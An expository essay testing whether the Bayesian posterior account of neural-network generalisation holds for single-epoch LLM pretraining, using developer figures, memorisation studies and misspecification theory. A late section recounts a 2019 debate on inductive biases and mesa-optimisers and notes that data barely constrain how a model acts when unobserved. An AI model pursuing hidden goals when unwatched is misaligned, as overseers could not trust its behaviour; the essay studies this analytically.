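# Single-epoch pretraining and the Bayesian posterior picture of large language models

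## The posterior picture and how language models are pretrained

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build one in stages. In the longest stage, pretraining, they adjust the network's weights (the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it computes) until it predicts a huge collection of documents well. The network trains on most of those documents about once.

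A large neural network can usually fit the same training data in a vast number of ways, most of which would give nonsense on new inputs, yet training tends to find ones that work. According to the Bayesian posterior picture, this is mostly due to the network and only slightly to the training method. On this view, training produces a function with roughly the probability that a network with random weights computes it, given that it fits the data. If this holds for language models, we can reason about what a model does on unfamiliar inputs by asking which functions random weights are most likely to produce. However, the experiments behind the picture used small networks that fitted their training data perfectly, and pretraining is very different from those experiments.

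### Predicting the next token

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Current vocabularies hold between 100,000 and 200,000 of them. At each position in a document, the network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1 and 0.69 for a probability of one half. An average loss of 1.3 means the network typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.27.

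Probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add. The summed loss over a corpus is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole corpus. Statisticians call that probability the likelihood, and Bayesian inference uses it to update the prior to a posterior.

At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a batch of text, computes how the average loss on that batch would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces that loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Most developers now use refinements of SGD, such as AdamW or Muon, which rescale the steps. One full pass over the training data is an epoch.

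Bayes' rule describes learning differently, as a reweighting of hypotheses. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. When data arrive, the rule multiplies that prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the hypothesis, and rescales the products so they sum to one. The resulting probabilities form the posterior, whose definition doesn't involve gradients, steps or a stopping time.

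### Two probabilities for the same function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, turned the comparison between SGD and Bayes' rule into something they could measure. Take a network and a probability distribution over its weights, usually a bell curve like the one from which programmers draw the starting weights. Every setting of the weights computes some function $f$. The prior $P(f)$ is the probability that a random draw of weights computes $f$. Now take a training set $S$ and throw away every draw that gets even one training example wrong. Among the draws that survive, the share computing $f$ is the Bayesian posterior:

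$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

Here $P(S\mid f)$ is 1 if $f$ labels every example in $S$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit $S$. Since $P(S)$ is the same for every function, the posterior probabilities of two functions that both fit the data have the same ratio as their prior probabilities, so any preference between them comes from the prior.

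The other quantity, $P_{SGD}(f\mid S)$, is the probability that training on $S$ from random weights returns $f$. It measures how many starting points lead to $f$. There is no obvious reason for this to match $P_B(f\mid S)$, which measures how much of the space of weights computes $f$, whether or not training would ever reach those weights.

To compare the two, Mingard and colleagues needed functions they could count. They used tasks with two possible labels and identified each function by the labels it gave to a small test set, typically 100 images. With 100 images, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each and was trained on 10,000 images from the MNIST dataset to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They also tried convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on 45,000 film reviews,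 and a small network on 301 radar measurements of the ionosphere.

To estimate $P_{SGD}$, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each function came out. They couldn't estimate $P_B$ by sampling random weights, because random weights almost never fit 10,000 images. Instead they used a Gaussian process, whose posterior they could sample or approximate. A Gaussian process is a statistical model of random functions, and it can exactly match a random network whose layers are infinitely wide.

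On the digits, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten for functions whose probabilities were many orders of magnitude above the average of about $10^{-30}$. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method. In samples of a million from each method, 913 functions appeared in both and accounted for 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process. The agreement improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

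The result is impressive, but rougher than the slogan "SGD is a Bayesian sampler" suggests, and the paper's full title ends with "Well, almost". A factor of ten is small compared with thirty orders of magnitude, but large if you want to predict which of two plausible functions a training run will produce. The optimiser's settings also affected the results. With Adam on the digits, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues treat such effects as second-order corrections, which seems fair for their question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all. They could also check the match only for functions common enough to appear in a sample. For the improbable ones, which make up nearly all of the $10^{30}$, they describe it as a conjecture.

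Every network in the comparison reached zero training error; the experimenters discarded any run that did not. They stopped training at the end of the first epoch in which the network classified all the training examples correctly, or, in a few experiments, dozens of epochs later. The networks had more than enough weights to fit the training data. The one trained on the digits has about 1.85 million, or roughly 185 for each training label.

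In a further experiment, more relevant to language, the group gave random labels to 20% of the training digits and again trained the networks to zero error, so they had to memorise the wrong labels too. The agreement between the two methods largely broke down. Functions found by both still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's, and the trained networks averaged 13.4% test error against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues suggest that training follows the prior only where the prior is lopsided enough to outweigh everything else that affects an optimiser. Noisy labels flatten the posterior, so other influences have more effect. Text is also noisy, since the same opening words lead to different continuations in different documents. The analogy is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that the result for clean labels carries over to language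 models.

Nobody can repeat the main experiment on a language model because it takes thousands of complete training runs. Mingard and colleagues also note that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples required. The alternative is to ask whether pretraining meets the conditions under which the experiment succeeded.

### Pretraining in 2025 and 2026

Several developers publish enough detail to answer that. The four models below are all mixtures of experts, in which many layers contain hundreds of parallel sub-networks (the experts) and a router sends each token through only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, each such layer has 384 routed experts and uses six per token, plus one more that processes every token. A mixture of experts therefore has two sizes, the total number of weights and the much smaller number active for any one token.

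The figures come from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* by Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, which describes a base model named MAI-Base-1. The ratios are simple divisions.

| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Training tokens | Tokens per total weight | Tokens per active weight | Passes over the data |
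|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 | about 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 475 | about 1 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,310 | 0.85 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 962 billion | 34.7 billion | 30 trillion | 31 | 865 | 1.03 on average |

MAI-Base-1 is the only model whose developer states the figure in the last column outright. DeepSeek-AI describes a corpus of "more than 32T tokens" and a training run of 33 trillion, which suggests a single pass. Kimi K2's corpus and training run are both 15.5 trillion tokens. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion.

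Microsoft AI's reported average of about one epoch conceals large differences between types of text. Training went over the mathematics 5.28 times and the code 2.22 times, but used only about half of the general web text and 6% of the leftover multilingual text. The average is near one because 8 trillion barely used multilingual tokens offset the repeated code. Counting each type of text only up to the number of distinct tokens it contains, at most 17 trillion of the 30 trillion training tokens were new to the model when it saw them. This is still far from the small-network regime, where training repeats the same examples until the network gets them all right. But "single-epoch" is an approximation, and it is least accurate for code and mathematics, which these developers care about most.

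The four runs have very similar learning-rate schedules. In each, the rate climbs from near zero over a brief warmup and ends the main run at a tenth of its peak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate stays at $2\times10^{-4}$ for most of training, then falls near the end to $2\times10^{-5}$ along a cosine curve. Kimi K2's rate has the same two values, staying constant for the first 10 trillion tokens and falling over the remaining 5.5 trillion. MAI-Base-1's rate starts to fall right after the warmup. Trinity Large has a separate peak rate for each of its two optimisers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens would make about 350,000 weight updates if every batch had the largest size, 94.4 million tokens. Some batches were smaller, so the true number is somewhat higher.

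The usual benchmark for tokens per weight is Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its ratio of 20 became the standard estimate of the best ratio for a fixed amount of compute. The four models have between three quarters of that ratio and about twice it if all weights are counted, and 24 to 65 times it if only active weights are counted. The same model can therefore look conventionally trained or extremely data-heavy. Microsoft AI counts active weights and calls its main run "over-trained", a deliberate choice that yields a smaller model for heavy use.

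Models without experts avoid this ambiguity because every weight is active for every token. A table by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, lists 214 tokens per weight for Llama 3-70B and 554 for Qwen2.5-32B, both from 2024.

Total weights are a fairer count than active weights for judging whether a network has room to fit its data exactly. Active weights determine how much computation each token receives, but a random draw from the prior sets all the weights, including those in experts that a given token never reaches, and all of them can store information about the training data. The total is also more favorable to the posterior picture. Even by this count, a current language model has 15 to 43 tokens for each weight, and each token is one choice among more than 100,000. The digit network, by contrast, had 185 weights for each one-bit label.

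### Two meanings of "limited by data"

People often describe language models as limited by data, which can mean two things. One concerns the ratio just computed, the number of tokens per weight. When it is high, the data constrain the weights heavily and leave little for anything else to determine. An August 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that, among models with downloadable weights, the ratio of tokens to active weights had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models stood at about 20 times the Chinchilla level.

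The other meaning is a shortage of new text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human writing at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run is already about a ninth the size of that stock. The shortage is more severe for the best material. MAI-Base-1's high-quality mathematics data, for example, comes to only 300 billion tokens.

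A high ratio of tokens to weights is different from a shortage of text, and neither implies the other. A small model trained on a small fraction of the web can have hundreds of tokens per weight while plenty of text remains unused. A trillion-weight model of a language with few written records would be short of text and have few tokens per weight. A high ratio makes pretraining less like the digit experiments, while a shortage makes it more like them in some respects, because it leads developers to repeat data.

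Training data can also repeat the same facts in new wording, which counts as fresh tokens. The Kimi Team had a language model rewrite factual documents in different styles and compared training on the rewritings with plain repetition. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, an early version of Kimi K2 scored 23.8% after ten epochs on the original text and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewritings. Sirovatka and colleagues describe more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text produced for Trinity Large, most of it rewritten web pages. Microsoft AI used no such text in pretraining and accepted more literal repetition, up to eight passes.

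### Four assumptions

To carry the posterior picture over from digit classifiers to language models, one has to assume four things about pretraining.

The model can fit its training data exactly. $P_B(f\mid S)$ as defined above needs at least one function that passes the test on every example, since otherwise $P(S)$ is zero and the formula divides by it. A language model cannot pass. Two documents that open with the same sentence and then diverge already make it impossible, because no model can give both continuations probability 1. Sheer volume is another obstacle. The loss curve in *Kimi K2* runs on an axis that bottoms out at 1.3. A loss of at least 1.3 over 15.5 trillion tokens leaves some 29 trillion bits of the corpus unpredicted, while the weights, at 16 bits each, can hold about 17 trillion bits in all. A better model would find regularities in part of that remainder, so the sum proves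 nothing by itself, but it gives an idea of how far from zero error these models finish. The natural repair is to replace the pass-or-fail likelihood with the one that log loss supplies:

$$P(f\mid S)\;\propto\;P(f)\,e^{-N L(f)}$$

where $N$ is the number of training tokens and $L(f)$ the average loss of $f$ on them. Functions now lose probability in proportion to how badly they predict, and none needs to be perfect.

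The posterior picture assumes that training runs to completion. The digit networks were trained until they made no errors on their training data. Language-model developers instead fix a token budget in advance and set the learning-rate schedule to fit it, and none of the four schedules continues training until the loss levels off. The Kimi Team write that a single epoch is not enough to absorb knowledge-heavy text fully. Microsoft AI ended pretraining with a fairly high learning rate because lowering it further gave worse results after reinforcement learning. A posterior conditions fully on all of the data, so a pretrained model may be better described as a snapshot of an unfinished process.

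Under Bayes' rule, the order of the examples does not matter, because the likelihood is a product and a product is the same in any order. In a single training pass, however, a document processed early moves the weights once and is followed by hundreds of thousands of updates, while one processed near the end moves them with a smaller step and is followed by few. Developers also choose the order deliberately, as with the three successive data mixtures for Trinity Large.

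With a pass-or-fail likelihood, the prior still matters after conditioning, because all the functions that pass are tied and only the prior can separate them. Under log loss, ties are rare. $N L(f)$ grows with every token while $P(f)$ stays fixed, so the prior's influence depends on how closely the competing functions match in loss. What the prior is for a language model is also less clear. MAI-Base-1 starts with the output of its attention layers at zero, and attention is the only part of the network that passes information from one token to another. Every function that its starting distribution can produce therefore ignores all the text before the current token. Taken literally as a prior, that distribution gives probability zero to anything resembling a language model, and no amount of data can raise a probability from zero. Mingard and colleagues allow the prior to use a different distribution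 from the one that starts training, and cite earlier work in which any reasonable choice gave much the same $P(f)$, but that work used networks far simpler than a transformer with 78 layers.

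## What trillions of tokens do to a prior

How much a prior still matters after $N$ tokens comes down to a subtraction. Take two hypotheses, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The posterior probability of each is $P(f)\,e^{-NL(f)}$ divided by the same constant. In the ratio of the two, the constant cancels, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{P(f_1\mid S)}{P(f_2\mid S)}=\log\frac{P(f_1)}{P(f_2)}+N\,[L(f_2)-L(f_1)]$$

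The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which stays the same however much data arrives. The second is the evidence, which is the number of tokens times the difference in loss per token. With logarithms to base 2, everything is in bits, and each bit doubles the odds. This holds even if the tokens aren't independent, because the loss at each position already accounts for the text before it.

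Suppose the prior puts $f_1$ at a disadvantage of 10 million bits, making it $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ times less probable than $f_2$ before any data. If random weights favour functions with short descriptions, $f_1$ could be a function that takes 1.25 megabytes more to write down. Suppose also that $f_1$ predicts text better by 0.00001 bits per token. After $10^{12}$ tokens it has gained $10^{12}\times10^{-5}=10^7$ bits, and the two functions are equally probable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run is 33 times that long, and by the end of it $f_1$ would lead by 320 million bits. Nobody would notice a difference of 0.00001 bits per token on a loss curve, since Kimi K2's loss of about 1.3 nats per token, or 1.9 bits, is roughly 190,000 times as large.

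Chance variation has little effect on this. If the gap between the two hypotheses varied independently by one bit from token to token, the total over $10^{12}$ tokens would typically differ from its expected value by about a million bits, a tenth of the handicap.

The saying that data swamp the prior applies to two fixed functions as the number of tokens grows, but developers add weights as well as tokens. If every 16-bit weight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro were drawn uniformly from all possible bit patterns, every function the network can compute would have a prior probability of at least $2^{-25.6\text{ trillion}}$, since the weights contain 25.6 trillion bits. Over 33 trillion tokens, that is a penalty of at most 0.78 bits per token. So the prior could in principle outweigh a large advantage in loss, if the better function needed nearly every weight set exactly right.

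Memorised details come closest to this case. Storing a random string of $k$ bits that occurs once in the corpus reduces the loss by at most $k$ bits. The possible strings share the prior between them, so functions that contain a particular string start, on average, with a prior penalty of at least $k$ bits, which the reduction in loss can at best offset. A regularity that recurs in millions of documents incurs its prior penalty once but reduces the loss every time it helps, which is why 10 million bits is a small penalty for a piece of general competence.

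### More text than the weights can hold

No language model can fit its training text exactly, so the pass-or-fail posterior rules out every function and cannot rank them, even by their prior probability. How far a model falls short of an exact fit depends on how much its weights can store.

The comparison of Kimi K2's weights with its corpus allowed 16 bits of storage per weight, but measured capacity is far lower. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains exactly $64\times11=704$ bits and doesn't help to predict any other, so the models could only memorise the text. After a million training steps, they calculated how many fewer bits it took to specify the dataset with the model's help, and counted those bits as memorised. The models memorised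 small datasets completely. On larger ones, the memorised total levelled off at an amount proportional to the number of weights. The average was 3.51 bits per weight at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit, and the result is usually quoted as 3.6.

These are lower bounds, since gradient descent may miss parameter settings that store more, but even reaching them took a lot of repetition. A million training steps, with 2,048 sequences per step, cover a dataset of 8 million sequences about 250 times. On a dataset of that size, one of the models stored only a little over half as much as it did on smaller ones.

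The constant depends on what the network has to store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, with random birthdays, universities and employers, and measured how much of this the models could reproduce. They found 2 bits per weight if each fact came up about 1,000 times during training, and 1 bit if it came up 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per weight for small transformers that memorised random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from their factual knowledge, takes a range of 2 to 4 bits from the earlier work. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts and the same total number of weights, although the mixture used just 8.8% of its weights for any one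 token. This supports using total weights to estimate storage.

The other quantity in the comparison is the information in the corpus that no model could predict. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) studies how loss falls with model size on web text from August 2026. Its fits assume a floor of about 0.32 nats, or 0.46 bits, per byte, and allow for values between 0.26 and 0.33 nats. At roughly four bytes per token, even a perfect model would be unable to predict about 1.8 bits of a typical token.

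The table below multiplies this out for four models. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two of them, Pro and the smaller Flash. The figures for Llama 3 8B come from Morris and colleagues, who use it as their example of a modern model. The last row is the smallest model in the open model family from *K2-Horizon* (2026).

| Model | Total weights | Training tokens | Capacity at 3.6 bits per weight | Unpredictable bits in the training text | Text to capacity |
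|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 60 trillion | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 59 trillion | 57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 29 billion | 27 trillion | 950 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 1.08 billion | 5 trillion | 3.9 billion | 9 trillion | 2,400 |

These numbers are rough because code and mathematics are more predictable than web pages, and repeated documents count more than once. But even if the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro were three times too high, the text would still exceed the measured capacity by a wide margin. If the network used its whole capacity to store the unpredictable part and did not generalise at all, it would save 0.17 bits per token.

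Trained models also show few traces of individual documents. Morris and colleagues tried to use loss to tell training sequences from unseen ones. They scored 0.546, where guessing gives 0.5, on a model with 1.56 billion weights trained on 171 million sequences (about seven tokens per weight). Every model in the table was trained on more tokens per weight than that.

One could loosen the pass-or-fail test to keep every function whose loss is below some threshold, but someone would have to choose the threshold because Bayes' rule doesn't provide one. The likelihood version needs no threshold because one bit of better fit always makes up for one bit of lower prior.

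### The closest of the wrong models

The likelihood version has its own problem. The usual guarantee that the posterior converges on the truth assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. But no setting of a transformer's weights exactly reproduces how people write, so every hypothesis is false, which makes the model class what statisticians call misspecified.

Posterior probabilities still have to sum to one, so the probability must go somewhere. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, it ends up confined to a particular set of one or more hypotheses. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved for a wide range of models that the posterior concentrates around the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true source. For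 text, this divergence is the expected number of extra bits per token needed to encode the text with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. A model's expected loss on new text is this divergence plus the text's inherent unpredictability, which is the same for all models. The closest hypothesis is therefore the one with the lowest expected loss, and the prior doesn't affect which one that is.

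The prior does help determine how quickly the posterior concentrates near the best hypothesis. The theorem has two main conditions. For $n$ observations, the prior probability of hypotheses within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best one must be at least about $e^{-Cn\varepsilon^2}$, for some constant $C$. The class must also be small enough that about $e^{n\varepsilon^2}$ suitably chosen sets can cover the alternatives. Both conditions are hard to check for a transformer with a trillion weights, but MAI-Base-1's starting distribution, taken as a prior, clearly fails the first.

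The theorem also assumes independent observations, but the tokens in a document depend on each other. Whole documents could be treated as the observations, although web pages also copy and respond to each other. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives conditions under which the posterior converges even when all the hypotheses are wrong and the data have complicated dependencies. However, *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that the standard assumption, that the prior puts some probability near the best hypothesis, isn't enough to guarantee convergence. The general tendency toward convergence probably carries over to language models, but these theorems are not a sound basis for estimating its rate.

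When two hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, chance variation in the data usually outweighs the prior in deciding between them. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the truth is a bell curve centred on 0, while the model class contains only bell curves of the same width centred at 1 or above, or at −1 or below. The curves at 1 and −1 are equally close to the truth. An observation $x$ shifts the log odds between them by $2x$ nats, up or down with equal chance. After 10,000 observations, the odds have typically drifted about 200 nats to one side, which gives nearly all the posterior to one of the two curves and overrules any moderate preference in the prior. The drift can reverse as more data arrive. Berk's paper also gives an example in which the posterior never settles within its final set.

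Suppose two language models have the same expected loss, but their losses on a single token typically differ by 0.1 bits, in either direction. Over 33 trillion independent tokens, chance alone would push the log odds between them to around 570,000 bits one way or the other. So even when two models have equal expected loss, the prior matters only if they make nearly the same prediction on nearly every token. Real training runs don't look much like draws from a posterior this sharp. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that beyond 25 bytes of training text per weight, more data hardly reduced the disagreement between small models trained from different random seeds.

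### Behaviour the data hardly test

The evidence about a particular behaviour is the number of tokens, times the fraction of tokens on which the behaviour makes a difference, times the bits at stake each time. Suppose a behaviour is relevant to one token in $10^{11}$, with 0.1 bits at stake. A run of $10^{13}$ tokens contains 100 relevant ones, and the evidence comes to

$$10^{13}\times10^{-11}\times0.1=10\text{ bits}$$

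Ten bits of evidence shift the odds by a factor of about 1,000, but a prior preference of 20 bits for the worse behaviour would still outweigh the evidence from the whole run. Even if one of the two hypotheses has the right probabilities, chance moves the total by about 5 bits in either direction. By contrast, a habit that matters on one token in a thousand, with the same 0.1 bits of evidence each time, produces a billion bits over the run.

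More text helps, but slowly. The 300 trillion tokens of public human writing that Villalobos and colleagues estimate exist would provide 300 bits of evidence about the rare behaviour if it stayed equally rare. The behaviour changes average loss by $10^{-12}$ bits per token, which is far too little to show up in any evaluation of loss.

Training data that never test a behaviour provide no evidence about it, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Kleijn and van der Vaart also cover this case. If several members of the model class differ only where observations can't fall, no amount of data from the same source can distinguish them.

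The data still influence untested behaviour, because the zero applies only to two functions that agree on everything the data test. A network might never have seen a certain pair of seven-digit numbers added together, but it has trained on plenty of other sums, and these count heavily against functions that can't add. Most of the remaining probability may belong to functions that also get the new sum right. On untested inputs, the posterior's predictions come from the functions that the data haven't ruled out, weighted by the prior. For addition, nearly all of that weight probably falls on the same answer. It might be more divided over what a model does when it has good reason to think that nobody is watching, because many different dispositions are compatible with the same skill at predicting ordinary text.

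Training may also extract less from the evidence than an ideal Bayesian would, who needs only one reliable statement of somebody's birthday to learn it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, networks stored half as much per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times as when it appeared 1,000 times. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless filler, the capacity for the 100-exposure facts fell by a further factor of 20. Placing a special marker before the useful text reduced this loss to a factor of two, which means much of the difficulty was in identifying which text to store.

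### The 2019 debate over inductive biases

Researchers on the AI Alignment Forum debated much of this before anyone had trained a language model on trillions of tokens. In *Inductive biases stick around*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), disputed a claim he had heard that the inductive biases of training will stop mattering as datasets and models grow. These biases are the tendency of training to produce some functions rather than others that the data also allow.

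His argument used double descent. As a network grows, its error on new data can fall, then rise around the size at which it can just fit its training set exactly, and then fall again. Beyond that size, called the interpolation threshold, every network has zero training error, so a better fit can't explain the second fall. evhub credited it to the implicit prior and concluded that "larger models can actually be simpler than smaller models" in the relevant sense. He cared because of mesa-optimisers, trained models that search for ways to reach an objective, possibly not the one their developers intended. He expected them to be simple, compressed policies, so a lasting preference for simplicity would make them more likely.

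In his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of the post, Rohin Shah accepted that double descent happens in some situations but doubted that it is common in realistic ones. He also expected powerful AI systems to be "severely underparameterized", which would put them below the threshold, where evhub's argument doesn't apply. He distinguished the effects of data and model size, which the original claim had conflated. More data weakens inductive biases if model size is fixed, while a bigger model strengthens them if the dataset is fixed, because one function has to be chosen from more candidates using the same information. Shah didn't think this undermined the case for mesa-optimisers, since humans are also underparameterised and should count as examples.

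Another commenter, samsamoa, pointed out that double descent appears only when a model is trained for much longer than necessary, and goes away if training stops once held-out error stops improving. In reply, evhub agreed that early stopping would probably remove the hump, but maintained that larger models also have better inductive biases. The post had also sketched how a Bayesian learner with a growing set of hypotheses could show double descent. Shah observed that this happens only when the best hypothesis was missing from the earlier, smaller sets, and evhub agreed that this was exactly his model.

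Pretraining has developed as Shah expected on parameter counts. When Morris and colleagues trained on real text, test loss got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. Current corpora exceed capacity by a factor of ten or far more, so double descent does little to explain why one large language model is better than another. But the post also argued that after only a few steps of training, a model hasn't updated much on its data and its inductive biases still matter a lot. This second argument doesn't require zero training error.

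The influence of inductive biases also depends on which two hypotheses the log odds compare, though Shah and evhub both discussed it as though it were a single quantity that goes up or down. Shah can be right about the functions that determine average loss while evhub is right about those that differ only in rare situations. Two models that predict text equally well but pursue different goals could easily differ only in such situations.

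Even there, one would need to know which functions the surviving prior favours. John Maxwell, commenting on the same post, noted that people use "simple" both for smooth functions and for functions with a short description, and that a function can be one without the other. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth, and a random walk is the reverse. The case for mesa-optimisers relies on SGD favouring short descriptions. If it favours smoothness instead, Maxwell saw no clear reason to expect it to find mesa-optimisers, and nobody in the thread replied.

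## Training on fresh data as descent on the population loss

*Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) gives a purely theoretical argument for expecting some agreement between SGD and Bayesian averaging in pretraining, even though SGD moves a single setting of the weights while Bayes' rule reweights many hypotheses. The argument is that the two methods have the same objective when every batch is new.

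### Why fresh batches are different

Suppose a network with weights $w$ gives probability $Q_w(y\mid x)$ to output $y$ on input $x$. In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token. Training over and over on the same $n$ examples lowers the empirical loss:

$$L_{\text{emp}}(w)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log Q_w(y_i\mid x_i)$$

If no input occurs twice and the network can compute any function, this loss is lowest when the network gives probability 1 to every $y_i$ in the training set. For example, a network that minimized this loss on a thousand numbered flips of a fair coin would give probability 1 to each recorded result. Aitchison identifies overfitting with this overconfidence.

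Developers would rather lower the population loss, which is the expected loss on new text from the same source:

$$L(w)=-\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\log Q_w(y\mid x)\right]$$

The population loss is lowest when the network predicts the source's own probabilities, so being certain about a coin flip raises the loss. Nobody can calculate this loss exactly, but a batch of new text gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Unbiased means that the gradient averaged over all the batches that could have been drawn equals the gradient of the population loss.

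This requires the batch to be independent of the current weights, given the source. On a first pass it is, because the weights depend only on earlier examples. By the second pass, the weights have already moved to fit the examples in the batch, so the batch no longer stands in for new text. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) derives the difference exactly for networks that only multiply matrices. With fresh batches, the sampling noise at one step is uncorrelated with the noise at any other, and the equations contain no term that lets a gap build up between training and test loss, whereas training repeatedly on one full batch produces such a term.

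A Bayesian also wants a low population loss but doesn't know the source. Each candidate source $\theta$ has its own population loss, and Bayesian decision theory recommends the predictions with the lowest average loss, where each candidate counts in proportion to its posterior probability. Averaging over candidates is the same as measuring log loss against a mixture of them, and log loss is lowest when the predictions equal the distribution that generates the data. The best predictions are therefore

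$$Q^*(y\mid x)=\int P(y\mid x,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid \text{data})\,d\theta$$

This is the posterior predictive, which Aitchison calls the Bayesian model average. It minimises the posterior expectation of the same loss that SGD descends using sampled data.

Aitchison concludes that explicitly Bayesian methods should neither reduce overfitting nor improve calibration in single-epoch pretraining, and that developers should probably not use them there because they require extra computation. When data repeat, ensembles and similar methods can still help. A model is calibrated if the tokens it gives a 30% probability come next about 30% of the time. Aitchison cites as evidence OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on next-token prediction after pretraining.

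### One objective, different answers

Two learners with the same objective can make different predictions after finitely many examples. Consider a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts heads with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$ and starts at $w=0$, or 50%. It sees one flip, which comes up heads, and the gradient step raises $w$ by half the learning rate. The predicted probability of heads becomes 51% with a learning rate of 0.1, 62% with a rate of 1, and 88% with a rate of 4. All three SGD steps use an unbiased estimate of the population loss gradient. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over the coin's bias would predict 67%. SGD would match that prediction with a learning rate of about 1.39, but only if someone chose the rate for that purpose.

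After many flips, any sensible learning-rate schedule or prior gives an estimate close to the coin's true bias. But for a fact that appears once in the corpus, a language model is like a learner who has seen one flip, whose estimate still depends heavily on the schedule or prior.

Unbiased gradients point in the right direction on average, but they don't determine how far training gets. Aitchison claims only that gradient descent with small enough learning rates will find an optimum, possibly a local one. Small learning rates require many steps, each step requires new text, and the developers of current models stop training while the loss is still falling. A local optimum is also a single setting of the weights, whereas the posterior predictive averages over every hypothesis that still has some probability.

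Calibration is a much weaker property than agreement with the posterior predictive. A weather forecaster who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. A network can probably become calibrated early in training, because a single scale factor on its final outputs controls its overall confidence, and training on fresh data corrects that factor quickly. GPT-4's calibration therefore supports Aitchison's practical advice but doesn't show that the model's predictions match the posterior predictive.

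For language models, training on fresh data also differs less from repeated training than the argument implies, because their weights couldn't store a whole corpus even after many passes. The independence condition matters more for small, valuable parts of the data that developers repeat, such as mathematics.

Inputs that the source never produces contribute nothing to the population loss or its gradient, just as they give a Bayesian no evidence. The outputs of an SGD-trained network on these inputs depend on how updates on other inputs affect them.

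### Small batches against large ones

An unbiased gradient can still be noisy. SGD noise is the difference between a batch's gradient and the gradient of the population loss, and its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. When training repeats the same data, many researchers have found that small batches produce better networks. A common explanation is that the noise moves SGD towards flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. If this also happened in pretraining, the noise would help determine which function the network learns.

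Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested this by training the same networks with different batch sizes, on fresh data ("online") and on repeated data ("offline"). They used three pairs of network and dataset:

- ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic set of 5 million small images. The offline runs repeated 50,000 of them.
- ConvNext-T, a larger image classifier, on ImageNet. The offline runs used a tenth of the images.
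- GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on C4, a collection of web text. The offline runs repeated about 100 million tokens.

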